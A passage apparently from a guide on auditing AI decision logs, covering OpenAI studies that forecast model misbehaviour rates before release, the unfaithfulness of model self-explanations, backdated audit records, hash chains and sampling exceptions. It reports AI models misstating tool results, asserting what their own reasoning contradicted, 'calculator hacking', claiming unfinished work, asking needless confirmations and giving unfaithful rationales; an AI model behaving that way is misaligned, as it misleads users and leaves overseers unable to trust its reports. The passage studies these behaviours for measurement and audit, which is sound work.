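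The best evidence on what an organisation's records of an old model can show about its replacement comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called deployment simulation. The researchers take real conversations with an old model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for particular kinds of bad behaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model to see how close the forecast was.

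The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI's own employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and all traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models. The results therefore don't directly cover an organisation like the benefits agency, which would probably use the API and send payslips as attachments.

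Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about the results of a web search. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some of the categories. In those categories, predictions from the simulation were correct for 12 of 13 large changes, compared with 7 for predictions from the difficult prompts.

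The forecasts of the rates themselves were less consistent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were around ten times bigger. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, taken from the appendix by Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 replies:

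| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating things as true that its own reasoning indicated were not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
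| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A forecast that GPT-5.2's rate would stay the same would have been too low by a factor of 3.2.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of cases they later observed. The simulation did better than the assumption that the old rate would continue in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average, so the results didn't support their hypothesis that it would be more accurate (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most for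 safety. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large.

The forecasts in the table were also made partly after the release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved their method after GPT-5.4 came out and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before they looked at the results. The first set didn't beat the old rates either.

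### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations users had already had with it. Any large gap between that result and the real rate had to come from the simulation.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. The old conversations were a fairly good substitute for the new ones, at least over a few months and with no major change in what the product could do. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming this would hold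 if a new model could do much more than the old one.

The researchers also looked at how much the rates varied from week to week while the model stayed the same. For the median category, the variation within one model's deployment was larger than the change from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, which would confirm that a system can change while its model stays the same. Some of it must be chance, because the GPT-5 sample had only about 14,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 7 in 100,000 would show up about once a week. The researchers tentatively conclude that they should have used only the most recent conversations, although a longer period gives better protection against seasonal effects.

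The benefits agency could use the same method in September by running the new model on 300 random applications from earlier in the year and having someone judge the recommendations afresh. If they were all correct, the agency could set an upper bound of about 1% on the model's estimated error rate for applications like those, before the model had affected any applicants. The 15 records from after the switch give a much looser bound of 18%. The agency should also run the old model on some of the same applications. If its recommendations differ noticeably from those in the log, the test doesn't match the live system, and the result for the new model is unreliable too.

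None of this shows how caseworkers will respond to the new recommendations. The test is also harder for an AI agent, because its next step depends on what its tools return. If the agent looks up an applicant's tax record, a test in September has to show it the record as it stood in March. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second AI model to simulate the tools' responses. When the second model had no extra help, an AI judge comparing real and simulated continuations mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An organisation that wants to test future agents in this way therefore has to keep what the tools returned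 as well as what the agent did.

Rare failures remain out of reach. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers can't get ChatGPT's logs, so OpenAI also tested whether public data could substitute for them. The public dataset WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

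The public data gave a rough idea of which problems were common and which were rare. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In a comparison limited to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would behave better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

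The predictions were much worse for six categories that mostly concern tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. They also give an average error of only 3.6 for a group made up mostly of those six categories, so the two figures must use different measures, and the 37 is hard to interpret. Larger errors in these categories still make sense, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% are only a greeting.

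WildChat's age (two to three years) or its source (different people, who knew that their chats would be published) could explain why it did worse than the private data. This experiment doesn't separate the two effects. An auditor can use public data to compare models or find problems worth investigating, but a prediction that could be wrong by a factor of 11 can't support a claim that an error rate is below 1%.

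### When old records still count

Old records are always relevant to claims about the past, however many times the agency has replaced its model since.

Past records can also support a claim about the present if the part of the system they cover hasn't changed. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they verify that the control is unchanged and that the company has effective controls over changes to its software. Auditors also have to consider the data the control depends on. A program that calculates interest may be unchanged and still give wrong answers because someone has altered the table of interest rates. A program designed for positive amounts may fail when it starts receiving negative ones. At the benefits agency, this approach would work well for a fixed rule that sends every application above a certain income to a senior caseworker, but it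 works badly for the model because new kinds of application can produce errors that no earlier test would have revealed.

Standard-setters differ on how long auditors can rely on an old test of a control. Australia's auditing standards board, AUASB, lets auditors of financial reports use tests from earlier audits if the control hasn't changed significantly and they retest it at least every third audit. They must test controls over significant risks every year. The PCAOB expects some evidence from the current year for every control auditors rely on, though evidence from past audits can reduce how much they need. Three years is too long for most AI systems. OpenAI, for example, released all four models in its study within about seven months.

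After the model changes, the old outputs lose most of their value, but the agency can still use the old inputs to test the new model. Known errors are especially useful. If re-review found 50 wrong recommendations by the old model, the agency should run the new model on those 50 applications before it goes live. Repeated errors would reveal problems the two models share. A perfect score would be weaker evidence, since the new model may go wrong on applications the old one handled correctly.

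An old error rate is also a reasonable first guess at a new model's rate, and OpenAI's results suggest that a better guess can be hard to find. But more than half of the rates in that study changed substantially. An agency that measured a 2% error rate in September could plan its October staffing around 2%, but it would need records from the new model, or a realistic test on old applications, before reporting that the rate was still below 3%.

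## Records written or changed after the event

The date on a record doesn't always show when somebody wrote it, and old records are of little use to an auditor who can't tell when they were written. A caseworker at the benefits agency may have waited until December, a week before the audit, to type his reason for a March override. The auditor would then be reading what he remembered, guessed or found convenient to say nine months later.

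### Kinds of late record

A *contemporaneous record* is one that the system or the person involved wrote when the event happened. Other records can still be evidence, but often of something different from what they describe.

| Kind of record | Example at the agency | What it can still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneous record | The caseworker types his reason as he overrides the model | What he did, and the reason he gave at the time |
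| Marked late entry | In June he adds a reason to a March override, and the software stores the June date | What he said in June about March, and that the reason was missing until then |
| Reconstruction | A supervisor pieces the case together from emails and phone records | Whatever the emails and phone records establish |
| Regenerated explanation | In December the agency asks the model why it recommended refusal in March | How the model answers that question in December |
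| Backdated record | In December he writes a reason and dates it 3 March | What he was willing to write in December |
| Fabricated record | He records a phone call that he never made | Nothing about the call, but if it comes to light, a reason to doubt his other records |

A reconstruction is limited by its sources. If the phone system logged a call to the applicant at 10:14 and the caseworker overrode the refusal at 10:31, he probably learned something from her first, but the phone record doesn't show what she told him.

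Even perfect timestamps would not expose a record that was false when it was written, and a backdated record may still be accurate. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, quotes a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a drug company. A microbiologist at the company had recorded that routine samples were collected, then admitted under questioning that nobody had taken them.

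### Why honest late records are biased

Most people who complete a record late aren't trying to deceive anyone, but they know things that they didn't know at the time.

Suppose a caseworker accepted a refusal in March and the applicant won her appeal in July. In August his supervisor asks him to fill in the missing reason. He now knows which document decided the appeal, and he may find it hard to remember how the file looked to him in March, which psychologists call hindsight bias. He may sincerely write that he had doubts about the payslips, or that nobody could have spotted the problem.

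Knowledge of outcomes can also create patterns in the log. Suppose 100 override records have no stated reason, and a re-review later found that the model was wrong in 60 of those cases. If the caseworkers know the findings when they fill in the missing reasons, they will tend to write "model error" for those 60 and something else for the other 40. In the log, the caseworkers will then appear to be excellent at recognising model errors, even though they learned of those errors from the re-review.

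Staff who know which files the auditor has chosen will also search harder for notes missing from those files and write fuller reasons. Even if everything they add is true, the sampled files will be more complete than the rest of the log, so they no longer show how good the agency's record-keeping is.

If the agency needs reasons written after the event, it should ask for them before the caseworkers learn the outcomes. It should ask about a random set of other files as well as the sampled ones. Each caseworker should also note what they already know about how the case ended.

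### The notice problem

Suppose 240 of the agency's 2,400 override records, or 10%, lack a stated reason. A random sample of 60 should contain about six of them, and the chance that it contains none is tiny:

0.9^60 = 0.0018, or about 0.2%

The auditor emails her list of 60 records on Monday and collects the files on Friday. In between, staff fill in the six reasons that had been left blank. She finds no gaps, and the usual formula gives her an upper bound of 4.9% on a rate that is really 10%. A bigger sample would make the error worse: with 300 records, staff would fill in about 30 gaps, and her upper bound would drop to 1%.

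Telling the agency which records the auditor will read does more damage than telling it only that an audit is coming, because staff can then fill the gaps in just those records. At five minutes each, filling six gaps takes half an hour, while filling all 240 would take 20 hours.

If she has already sent the list, she can still look for signs of tidying. She can draw another 60 records and collect them on the spot. Suppose these have six gaps and the first 60 have none. If nobody had touched either sample, all six gaps would fall in the second one only about 1.4% of the time. She can also read the first 60 records in a backup from before she sent the list, or check whether staff edited them more often that week than they edited other records.

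Financial auditors face the same temptation when regulators inspect their work. Bramwell (2025), in *Three Accounting Firms Got in Trouble for Breaking PCAOB Rules*, quotes the disciplinary order against Goldman & Co., a firm in Georgia. The firm should have completed its file on one audit by 14 May 2023. On 31 May the PCAOB told the firm it had selected that audit for inspection, and between 6 and 22 June staff changed 28 work papers and added four. In July 2025 the PCAOB censured the firm and fined it $25,000 for failing to assemble a complete file on time. It did not charge the firm with falsifying anything.

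### Rules in auditing and drug manufacturing

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* governs how auditors of listed companies document their work. The auditor must finish all necessary procedures before releasing the report, then archive a complete and final set of papers within 14 days. After that date, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds a paper must record the date, the preparer's name, and the reason for adding it.

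The limit used to be 45 days. The PCAOB (2024) shortened it for audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 at firms with more than 100 listed clients, and a year later at all others. Bramwell, in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, reports that the change should leave less opportunity for improper alteration. A deadline gives inspectors a date after which any unexplained change is a violation, but it can't stop anyone from editing a file. Goldman & Co. made its changes after even the old 45-day deadline had passed.

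*AS 1215* also covers work an auditor may have done but didn't document. She needs other persuasive evidence that she did it. Her spoken explanation alone isn't enough, although she can use it to clarify written evidence. By that standard, a caseworker's assurance that he always opens the file would not make up for a blank "file opened" box.

Drug manufacturers have much less time, because US regulations require them to document certain activities "at the time of performance". The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains what the agency expects. A laboratory can't write results on scraps of paper, copy them into the official notebook and throw the scraps away. It should save electronic data after each step rather than at the end of a series, and nobody should be able to change the data without leaving a record. The people who administer the computer system should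 be independent of those responsible for its contents. The guidance is not binding, but the regulations it explains are. PharmTech (2026) reported in February that the data integrity requirements had not changed.

Some manufacturers fall well short of this. *FDA Warning Letter for inadequate Batch Record Review* describes a Chinese maker of drug ingredients where inspectors found production records with missing data. The quality department had used sticky notes to tell operators to enter the missing data. In other documents, staff had intentionally left spaces blank to complete later.

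The benefits agency could combine the two approaches. Its software could require a reason before saving an override, so that most reasons would be written at the time, though some caseworkers would type "see file" to get past the screen. The software would close the record to edits at midnight, and anyone with more to say would have to add a new entry with a date, a name and an explanation. An auditor could then count the late reasons separately.

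### Two cases of altered audit papers

The PCAOB's *Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing Sanctions* (2025) describes how Heber Maughan, a partner at the accounting firm MaughanSullivan, altered the papers for eight audits. In December 2019 the PCAOB told him that it would inspect his firm. In late January 2020 he created three work papers for an audit whose file should have been final eight months earlier. Two were checklists, and he backdated his sign-offs on them to February and March 2019. The sign-offs confirmed that the firm had adequately documented its work.

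He learned of a second inspection in December 2022 and began creating and changing papers the same day. After the inspectors told him which four audits they had selected, he added tick marks and comments describing procedures that the firm had supposedly performed. He also made lists of papers that a second reviewer had supposedly signed off in the spring and summer of 2022, although some didn't exist until December or later. He then converted the files to PDF and gave them to the inspectors.

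On 11 February 2025 the PCAOB censured Maughan, barred him from working with any firm it regulates and fined him $10,000. It would have fined him $75,000 if he had been able to afford it. He settled without admitting or denying the findings.

An auditor of decision logs can look for similar impossibilities, such as a supervisor's approval dated before the document it approves. She needs the original files for this, because a PDF copy of a spreadsheet usually lacks the spreadsheet's edit history and may show only the date of conversion. The FDA accepts an electronic copy as a true copy only if it preserves the associated data needed to reconstruct what happened.

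The other case involved a much larger firm, KPMG. According to *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022), published by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, an independent tribunal found that KPMG staff had misled the regulator's inspectors. They had created meeting minutes and working papers for the inspections and presented them as documents from the original audits. One employee had written false minutes on a colleague's instructions. The tribunal found that he had not been dishonest but had acted without the integrity required of an accountant. KPMG reported the misconduct itself, which helped reduce its fine from £20 million to £14.4 million.

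The complaint didn't allege that KPMG had carried out either audit badly or that the companies' accounts were wrong. People sometimes falsify evidence of work they did properly, perhaps because they forgot to document it, so a backdated reason doesn't show that an override was a mistake. If the benefits auditor finds one, she should treat the override as having no reason recorded at the time, and check that caseworker's other records more carefully.

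Disclosing late changes helps but may not be enough. In June the PCAOB (2025) sanctioned another firm, Heaton & Co., that had made significant changes to its papers just before an inspection. The firm had generally disclosed the changes, but it had failed to assemble its files on time.

### Explanations a language model writes afterwards

An agency that uses a language model can produce a missing explanation in seconds by showing the model the March application again in December and asking why it recommended refusal. The answer will probably be *plausible*, meaning that it sounds convincing, but an auditor needs a *faithful* answer, one that reflects what led to the decision.

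Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give several reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own decisions. The same model can give different explanations for the same input on different runs. Asking for an explanation can change the decision itself. They also argue that a model writes its explanation in the same way as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its answer.

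Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer some evidence against that last argument. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as judging from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted what it would answer in a similar case, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

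(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its own decision-making that an outsider's lack.

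Still, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians, it chose to swerve.

An explanation written in December is probably less reliable than these results suggest, because the models in the study explained their answers immediately before or after giving them. If the benefits agency replaced its model in October and asks the new one about a March refusal, the new model is explaining another model's decision and has no special knowledge of it.

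Two studies of smaller models are less encouraging. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. For example, they might change a question about why Jordan stayed late at the office to ask why Jordan *secretly* stayed late. If that changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. In two models with about 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation was close to zero. Cheah and colleagues warn that without training to correct this, explanations can become "a fabricated paper trail". Training the models to mention influential words, and only those, raised the correlation to as much as 0.66, but the improvement carried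 over poorly to other kinds of insertion.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among several candidate answers, each with a short profile. The models then had to name one candidate they had ruled out and say what its profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile, so anyone with the input could see that the stated reason was false.

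Rastogi also added the missing fact to the rejected profile and asked the models to choose again. In one group of three models, this moved the choice to that candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The difference wasn't statistically significant in a second group of three models, or when the first group had six candidates instead of four. The clearest result was that, with six candidates, an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when added to the profile the model had criticised than when added to one it hadn't mentioned.

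These studies used different tests, and their results don't give a reliability figure for the agency's model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem", because researchers can't observe the decision process directly and each substitute measure depends on its own assumptions.

The auditor can still use a regenerated explanation as a lead. Suppose the model explains that it recommended refusing housing support because the woman had supplied only one payslip. The auditor can take four steps:

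1. Check the stored input. If it contains two payslips, the explanation is wrong.
2. Run the same model version on the unchanged input several times, to see whether it still recommends refusal.
3. Add the second payslip and run it again.
4. Add an irrelevant document instead, to see whether any addition would have changed the result.

If adding the payslip is the only change that turns the refusal into a grant, she has good evidence that the missing payslip mattered. That evidence comes from the model's behaviour in the test rather than from its explanation of the refusal. She can run the test only if the agency kept the input, the settings and access to the old model.

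An explanation that the model wrote in March is better, if the log stored it then. It may be just as unfaithful, but it establishes what the caseworker could have read before he accepted the refusal.

### Hash chains

Deadlines and rules about additions depend on people obeying them. Cryptographic hashes can reveal when they haven't. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and it changes if anyone alters the record. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to create a second record with the same hash.

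A *hash chain* links the records together:

1. The software computes a code from the first record.
2. It joins that code to the second record and computes a new code from both.
3. It joins the new code to the third record, and so on.

Each code therefore depends on every earlier record. If somebody edits record 40, its stored code no longer matches. To pass the check, they would have to replace that code and the code of every later record.

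An administrator with full control of the log can rewrite the chain in a few seconds, and the rewritten chain will pass. To detect this, the auditor needs a copy of the latest code kept where the administrator can't reach it. The auditor can also use that copy to detect the loss of the newest records, if it was made after those records were added to the chain. Shaw's chains failed to reveal such a loss after a crash.

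Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* recommends signing each entry as well, with a key that the AI agent doesn't hold, and storing the signed receipts where the agent can't change them. The writer, who is building a product of this kind, acknowledges that Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't use the word "tamper-proof". An auditor can often confirm an unprotected record from a letter or an appeal file, so he goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if somebody could have altered it undetected. Signing also can't ensure that the system records the right events, although he suggests that any signed chain following his principles would satisfy the aim of Article 12.

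### Merkle trees and outside timestamps

To check a hash chain from the beginning, the auditor needs every record in it. The agency may not want to give her 120,000 people's benefit files so that she can verify 60. A *Merkle tree* solves this by combining the codes in pairs. With four records, it works like this:

- A, B, C and D are the codes of records 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- E is the code of A and B together, and F is the code of C and D together.
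- The *root* is the code of E and F together.

The auditor can check record 3 without seeing records 1, 2 or 4. She needs only record 3, D, E and the root. She computes C from the record, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. If her result matches the root that the agency gave her earlier, record 3 is unchanged.

Each doubling of the log adds only one code to the check. In a log of 120,000 records, she needs 17 codes for each record she checks, or about 1,000 for a sample of 60. The software should add a random value to each record before computing its code. Otherwise somebody could guess the contents of a short record and test the guess against the code. When the agency deletes an old record, it can keep the code so the other records can still be checked.

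The root shows that a record hasn't changed since somebody computed the root, but not when that was. For that, the agency can use an independent timestamping service:

1. The agency sends the service the root, which reveals nothing about individual applicants.
2. The service adds the time from its own clock and signs the root and the time together.
3. The agency keeps the signed receipt.
4. The auditor later checks the signature and compares the root in the receipt with the one she computes.

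If the root hash recomputed from the records matches the one on the timestamp receipt, the records existed in their present form by the time on the receipt. They may be older, and the dates inside them may be wrong. For example, if a caseworker writes a reason on 20 December but dates it 3 March, and the agency has the records timestamped that night, the receipt and the hash tree will both be valid even though the date on the reason is false.

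If the agency has obtained a timestamp every night, the auditor can catch someone who writes a reason later and dates it 3 March. She asks for the codes that connect the reason to the root from 3 March, and the agency can't produce them because the reason wasn't in the log that night. People have less than a day to backdate a record undetected when timestamps are nightly, but up to a year when they are annual.

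### Fixing the log before drawing the sample

An auditor can prevent the notice problem by making the agency commit to the contents of its log before anyone knows which records she will read. The procedure needs no special equipment:

1. The auditor and the agency agree on the period, the sample size and the rule for drawing the sample.
2. The agency exports every record for the period, numbers them, and computes the root.
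3. It sends the root and the number of records to the auditor, and gets an outside timestamp for both.
4. They wait for a random number that neither of them can control or predict, such as the result of the next national lottery draw.
5. Software uses that number as the seed for a repeatable draw of 60 records, like the one Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues used.
6. The agency hands over those 60 records, along with the codes that connect each one to the root.
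7. The auditor checks every record against the root before she reads it.

The agency must commit to only one root. If it could commit to several versions of the log, it could wait for the lottery result and submit whichever version gave the cleanest sample.

Suppose 240 of the log's 2,400 override records still lack a reason, and the auditor draws 60. About six of those will lack a reason, the same proportion as in the full log. By then staff can see which records she drew, but if they fill in a missing reason, the record will no longer match the root. They can still submit the reason as a marked late entry, which she can read alongside the original.

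The procedure proves that the sampled records haven't changed since the agency sent the root, which it did before anyone could know which records would be sampled. It doesn't protect the log from earlier changes. If the agency learns in October of a December audit, staff have time to fill all 240 gaps. With nightly roots, the auditor could detect this too by asking for each sampled record as it stood on the night of the override.

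The procedure also doesn't show that the log is complete. The 6,000 decisions from the overnight service were never in the export, so the root is valid without them, and the auditor still has to trace letters and payments back to the log. The agency could also add thousands of invented, flawless records to dilute the bad ones. To guard against that, she should trace some of the sampled records to a real applicant and a real letter.

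A valid root is no evidence that a record was true when somebody wrote it. If a caseworker ticks "file opened" at 10:31 without opening the file, the software will preserve the false tick. To detect this, the auditor needs evidence that the caseworker didn't write, such as the document system's record of who opened the file and when.

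## Missing files, anomalies and other exceptions in the sample

Freezing the log in advance stops staff from tidying the sampled records, but the auditor may still be unable to test every record she draws. Some files will be missing, and others will turn out to be test entries or cases that skipped the normal process. Staff may also ask her to disregard a failure. She needs a rule for each of these *exceptions* before she starts, because a few of them can change her result more than hundreds of ordinary records.

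| Exception | Example at the benefits agency | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file the agency can't produce | The appeals team has locked it | Look for other evidence, and if there is none, count a deviation | The file may be missing because something went wrong |
| A voided or test case | An engineer submitted a made-up application | Check that it really is one, then replace it | Nobody made a real decision |
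| An emergency bypass | During a flood, caseworkers approve housing support without opening the file | Examine all bypasses separately, and count them against any claim that staff always open the file | They are rare and risky, and follow different rules |
| A system error sent to manual handling | The model times out and a caseworker decides alone | Replace it in a test of the model, but keep it in a test of the whole process | The model recommended nothing, but the applicant still got a decision |
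| A record with only a late entry | A caseworker typed his March reason in December | Count a deviation if the test requires a record made at the time, and otherwise rely on older evidence | The entry shows only what he said in December |
| A failure said to be a one-off | A manager blames a trainee who has left | Count it, unless strong evidence shows that it doesn't represent other cases | Nearly every failure has its own story |

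Emergency bypasses need a separate sample because a general one contains so few. If caseworkers used the emergency procedure 600 times in the year, a random sample of 300 decisions would have a 22% chance of containing none of them. The auditor should get a list of all 600 and test them against the emergency rules, for example whether somebody with authority declared the emergency and whether a caseworker checked the file afterwards. She should also check the dates, because if the bypasses continued for months after the flood, staff may have been using the procedure as a shortcut.

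Replacing sampled cases that ended in system errors can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the model times out mostly on long applications with many documents. If the auditor replaces these with other applications, she measures the model's accuracy on easier ones. That is fine for a claim about the recommendations the model made, but she should report how many applications it failed to process.

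### When to replace a record

Under IAASA's edition of ISA 530, an auditor replaces a sampled item only if her test doesn't apply to it. For example, she may draw a voided cheque when testing whether somebody authorised each payment. Once she is satisfied that staff voided it properly, she tests another cheque instead.

If a document is lost, the test still applies but the auditor can't carry it out. She should look for other suitable evidence, and if she finds none, ISA 530 requires her to treat the item as a deviation. Under AS 2315, the PCAOB's standard, she should "ordinarily" do so, and should also consider why she couldn't test the item.

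Some American healthcare companies have signed agreements with the government that require outside reviews of their billing. Law Insider's *Replacement Sampling* quotes a clause from several of these agreements that rules out replacing sampled items whose documentation is missing.

Where replacement is allowed, the auditor should take the next record number in her original random sequence, so that nobody can choose the substitute. She should also check that the discarded record is what the agency says it is, since labelling a bad decision as a test would be an easy way to hide it. For a test entry, she can check that no letter or payment went to the made-up applicant. She should also count the discarded records, because they affect the estimate of how many real decisions the agency made. If 3 of her 300 records are test entries, then probably about 1,200 of the log's 120,000 records are too,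 and the agency made fewer than 120,000 real decisions.

### Twelve missing files out of 300

Suppose the auditor draws 300 records at random. The agency can't produce 12 of them, and the other 288 show no deviations. The deviation rate in her sample is between 0%, if none of the 12 missing decisions was a deviation, and 4%, if all 12 were.

The usual formula gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the error rate for the whole log, whether she leaves the 12 out or replaces them with clean records. If she counts them as deviations, the bound is 6.4%.

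The lower figure could easily be wrong. Suppose the agency can't produce the files for 4,800 of its 120,000 decisions, and that half of those 4,800 decisions were wrong and every other decision was right. A random sample of 300 would then contain, on average, 12 missing files and 288 files with no errors. The auditor would report an error rate of at most 1%, or 1,200 decisions, when the agency had made 2,400 wrong decisions.

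GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, tells auditors in its manual that they may not need to examine missing items if counting them all as deviations wouldn't change the conclusion. Counting all 12 missing files as deviations gives the benefits auditor an upper bound of 6.4%, so she could stop there if the tolerable rate were 10%. If it were 5%, she would have to find other evidence, such as a backup or the applicant's own copies, that at least four of the 12 decisions were right. If she could do this for nine, three deviations would remain and the bound would fall to 2.6%.

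Election auditors have proved that the strict approach is safe. In some American elections, officials check a computer count by drawing paper ballots at random from a list of their storage locations. The list may include a 142nd ballot in a box that holds only 140. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) recommends pretending that the missing ballot was found and contained whatever would cast the most doubt on the reported winner.

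The proof starts from the case where the list has the right total but puts some ballots in the wrong boxes. Every empty place on the list then corresponds to a real ballot that the list omits somewhere else. If officials could move the omitted ballots into the empty places, each ballot would have the correct chance of selection. Replacing the real votes on those ballots with the worst possible votes can only weaken the evidence for the winner. The audit is therefore at least as likely to lead to a full hand count when the reported result is wrong.

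The officials need to assume the worst only about missing ballots that they draw. They don't need to know how many are missing, as long as they have an upper limit on the total number of ballots. The benefits auditor could use the same method for the 6,000 decisions that never reached the log. If the agency sent 120,000 letters but has only 114,000 records, she can draw numbers from 1 to 120,000 and count any number above 114,000 as a deviation.

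The method doesn't depend on why a ballot is missing. *MERGE* (2024), a design for in-person voting at remote locations, uses the method because paper ballots may be delayed or lost in the post, usually through no one's fault.

### The case for leniency

Most missing files probably have innocent explanations. A caseworker may have saved a scan in the wrong folder, or a folder may have been lost in a move to new storage. If so, counting all 12 as wrong decisions makes the agency look worse than it is, and the result reflects its filing more than its decisions.

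Strict rules can also hurt the people whose documents are missing. Reviewers for SNAP, the main US food benefit programme, check a sample of cases to measure how often states pay the wrong amount. APHSA's *Comment Letter on SNAP Quality Control 310 Handbook* (2023), from an association of state agencies, objects to a federal policy introduced in the 2022 fiscal year. Under that policy, if any required verification was missing from certain forms or entered incorrectly, reviewers had to treat the form as incomplete and the household as ineligible since its last certification or reporting period. APHSA said this had harmed clients and worsened states' error rates, and asked the government to cancel the resulting demands for repayment. States have an interest in low error rates, but they are right that a missing document doesn't make a family ineligible. An auditor who counts a missing file as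 a deviation should count it against the agency, not the applicant.

But files may also be missing because something went wrong, as with the locked appeal files. In the American unemployment audits, claimants who didn't answer the questionnaire had nearly twice the error rate of those who did. And if missing files didn't count, an agency could pass an audit by losing its worst ones. Removing 12 bad files from the sample would leave the auditor with the same 288 clean records as in the example.

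I think leniency is reasonable for a best estimate but not for an upper bound. If the auditor has good evidence that the files went missing by accident, the true rate is probably much closer to 0% than to 4%, and she can say so. But an upper bound is supposed to hold even if she is wrong about that. Counting the files as deviations also gives the agency a reason to find them.

SNAP's rules contain a compromise for incomplete samples. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the government raises a state's error rate if the state completes less than 98% of its required sample:

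adjusted rate = rate + 2(1 − *C*)*S*

Here *C* is the share of the sample that the state completed, and *S* is the standard error of its error rate. Suppose the benefits auditor finds 14 errors in the 288 files she can read, a rate of 4.9% with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Since *C* is 0.96, the formula adds 0.1 points and gives 5.0%. Counting the 12 missing files as errors would give 8.7%, so the formula's adjustment is very small. In a sample with no errors it could disappear, because the textbook standard error is then zero.

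### Failures said to be one-offs

Suppose the auditor draws 60 records to test whether caseworkers open the file before accepting a refusal. She sets a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and plans to accept the control only if all 60 records show no deviations. If the true rate were 5%, she would still have a 4.6% chance of accepting the control.

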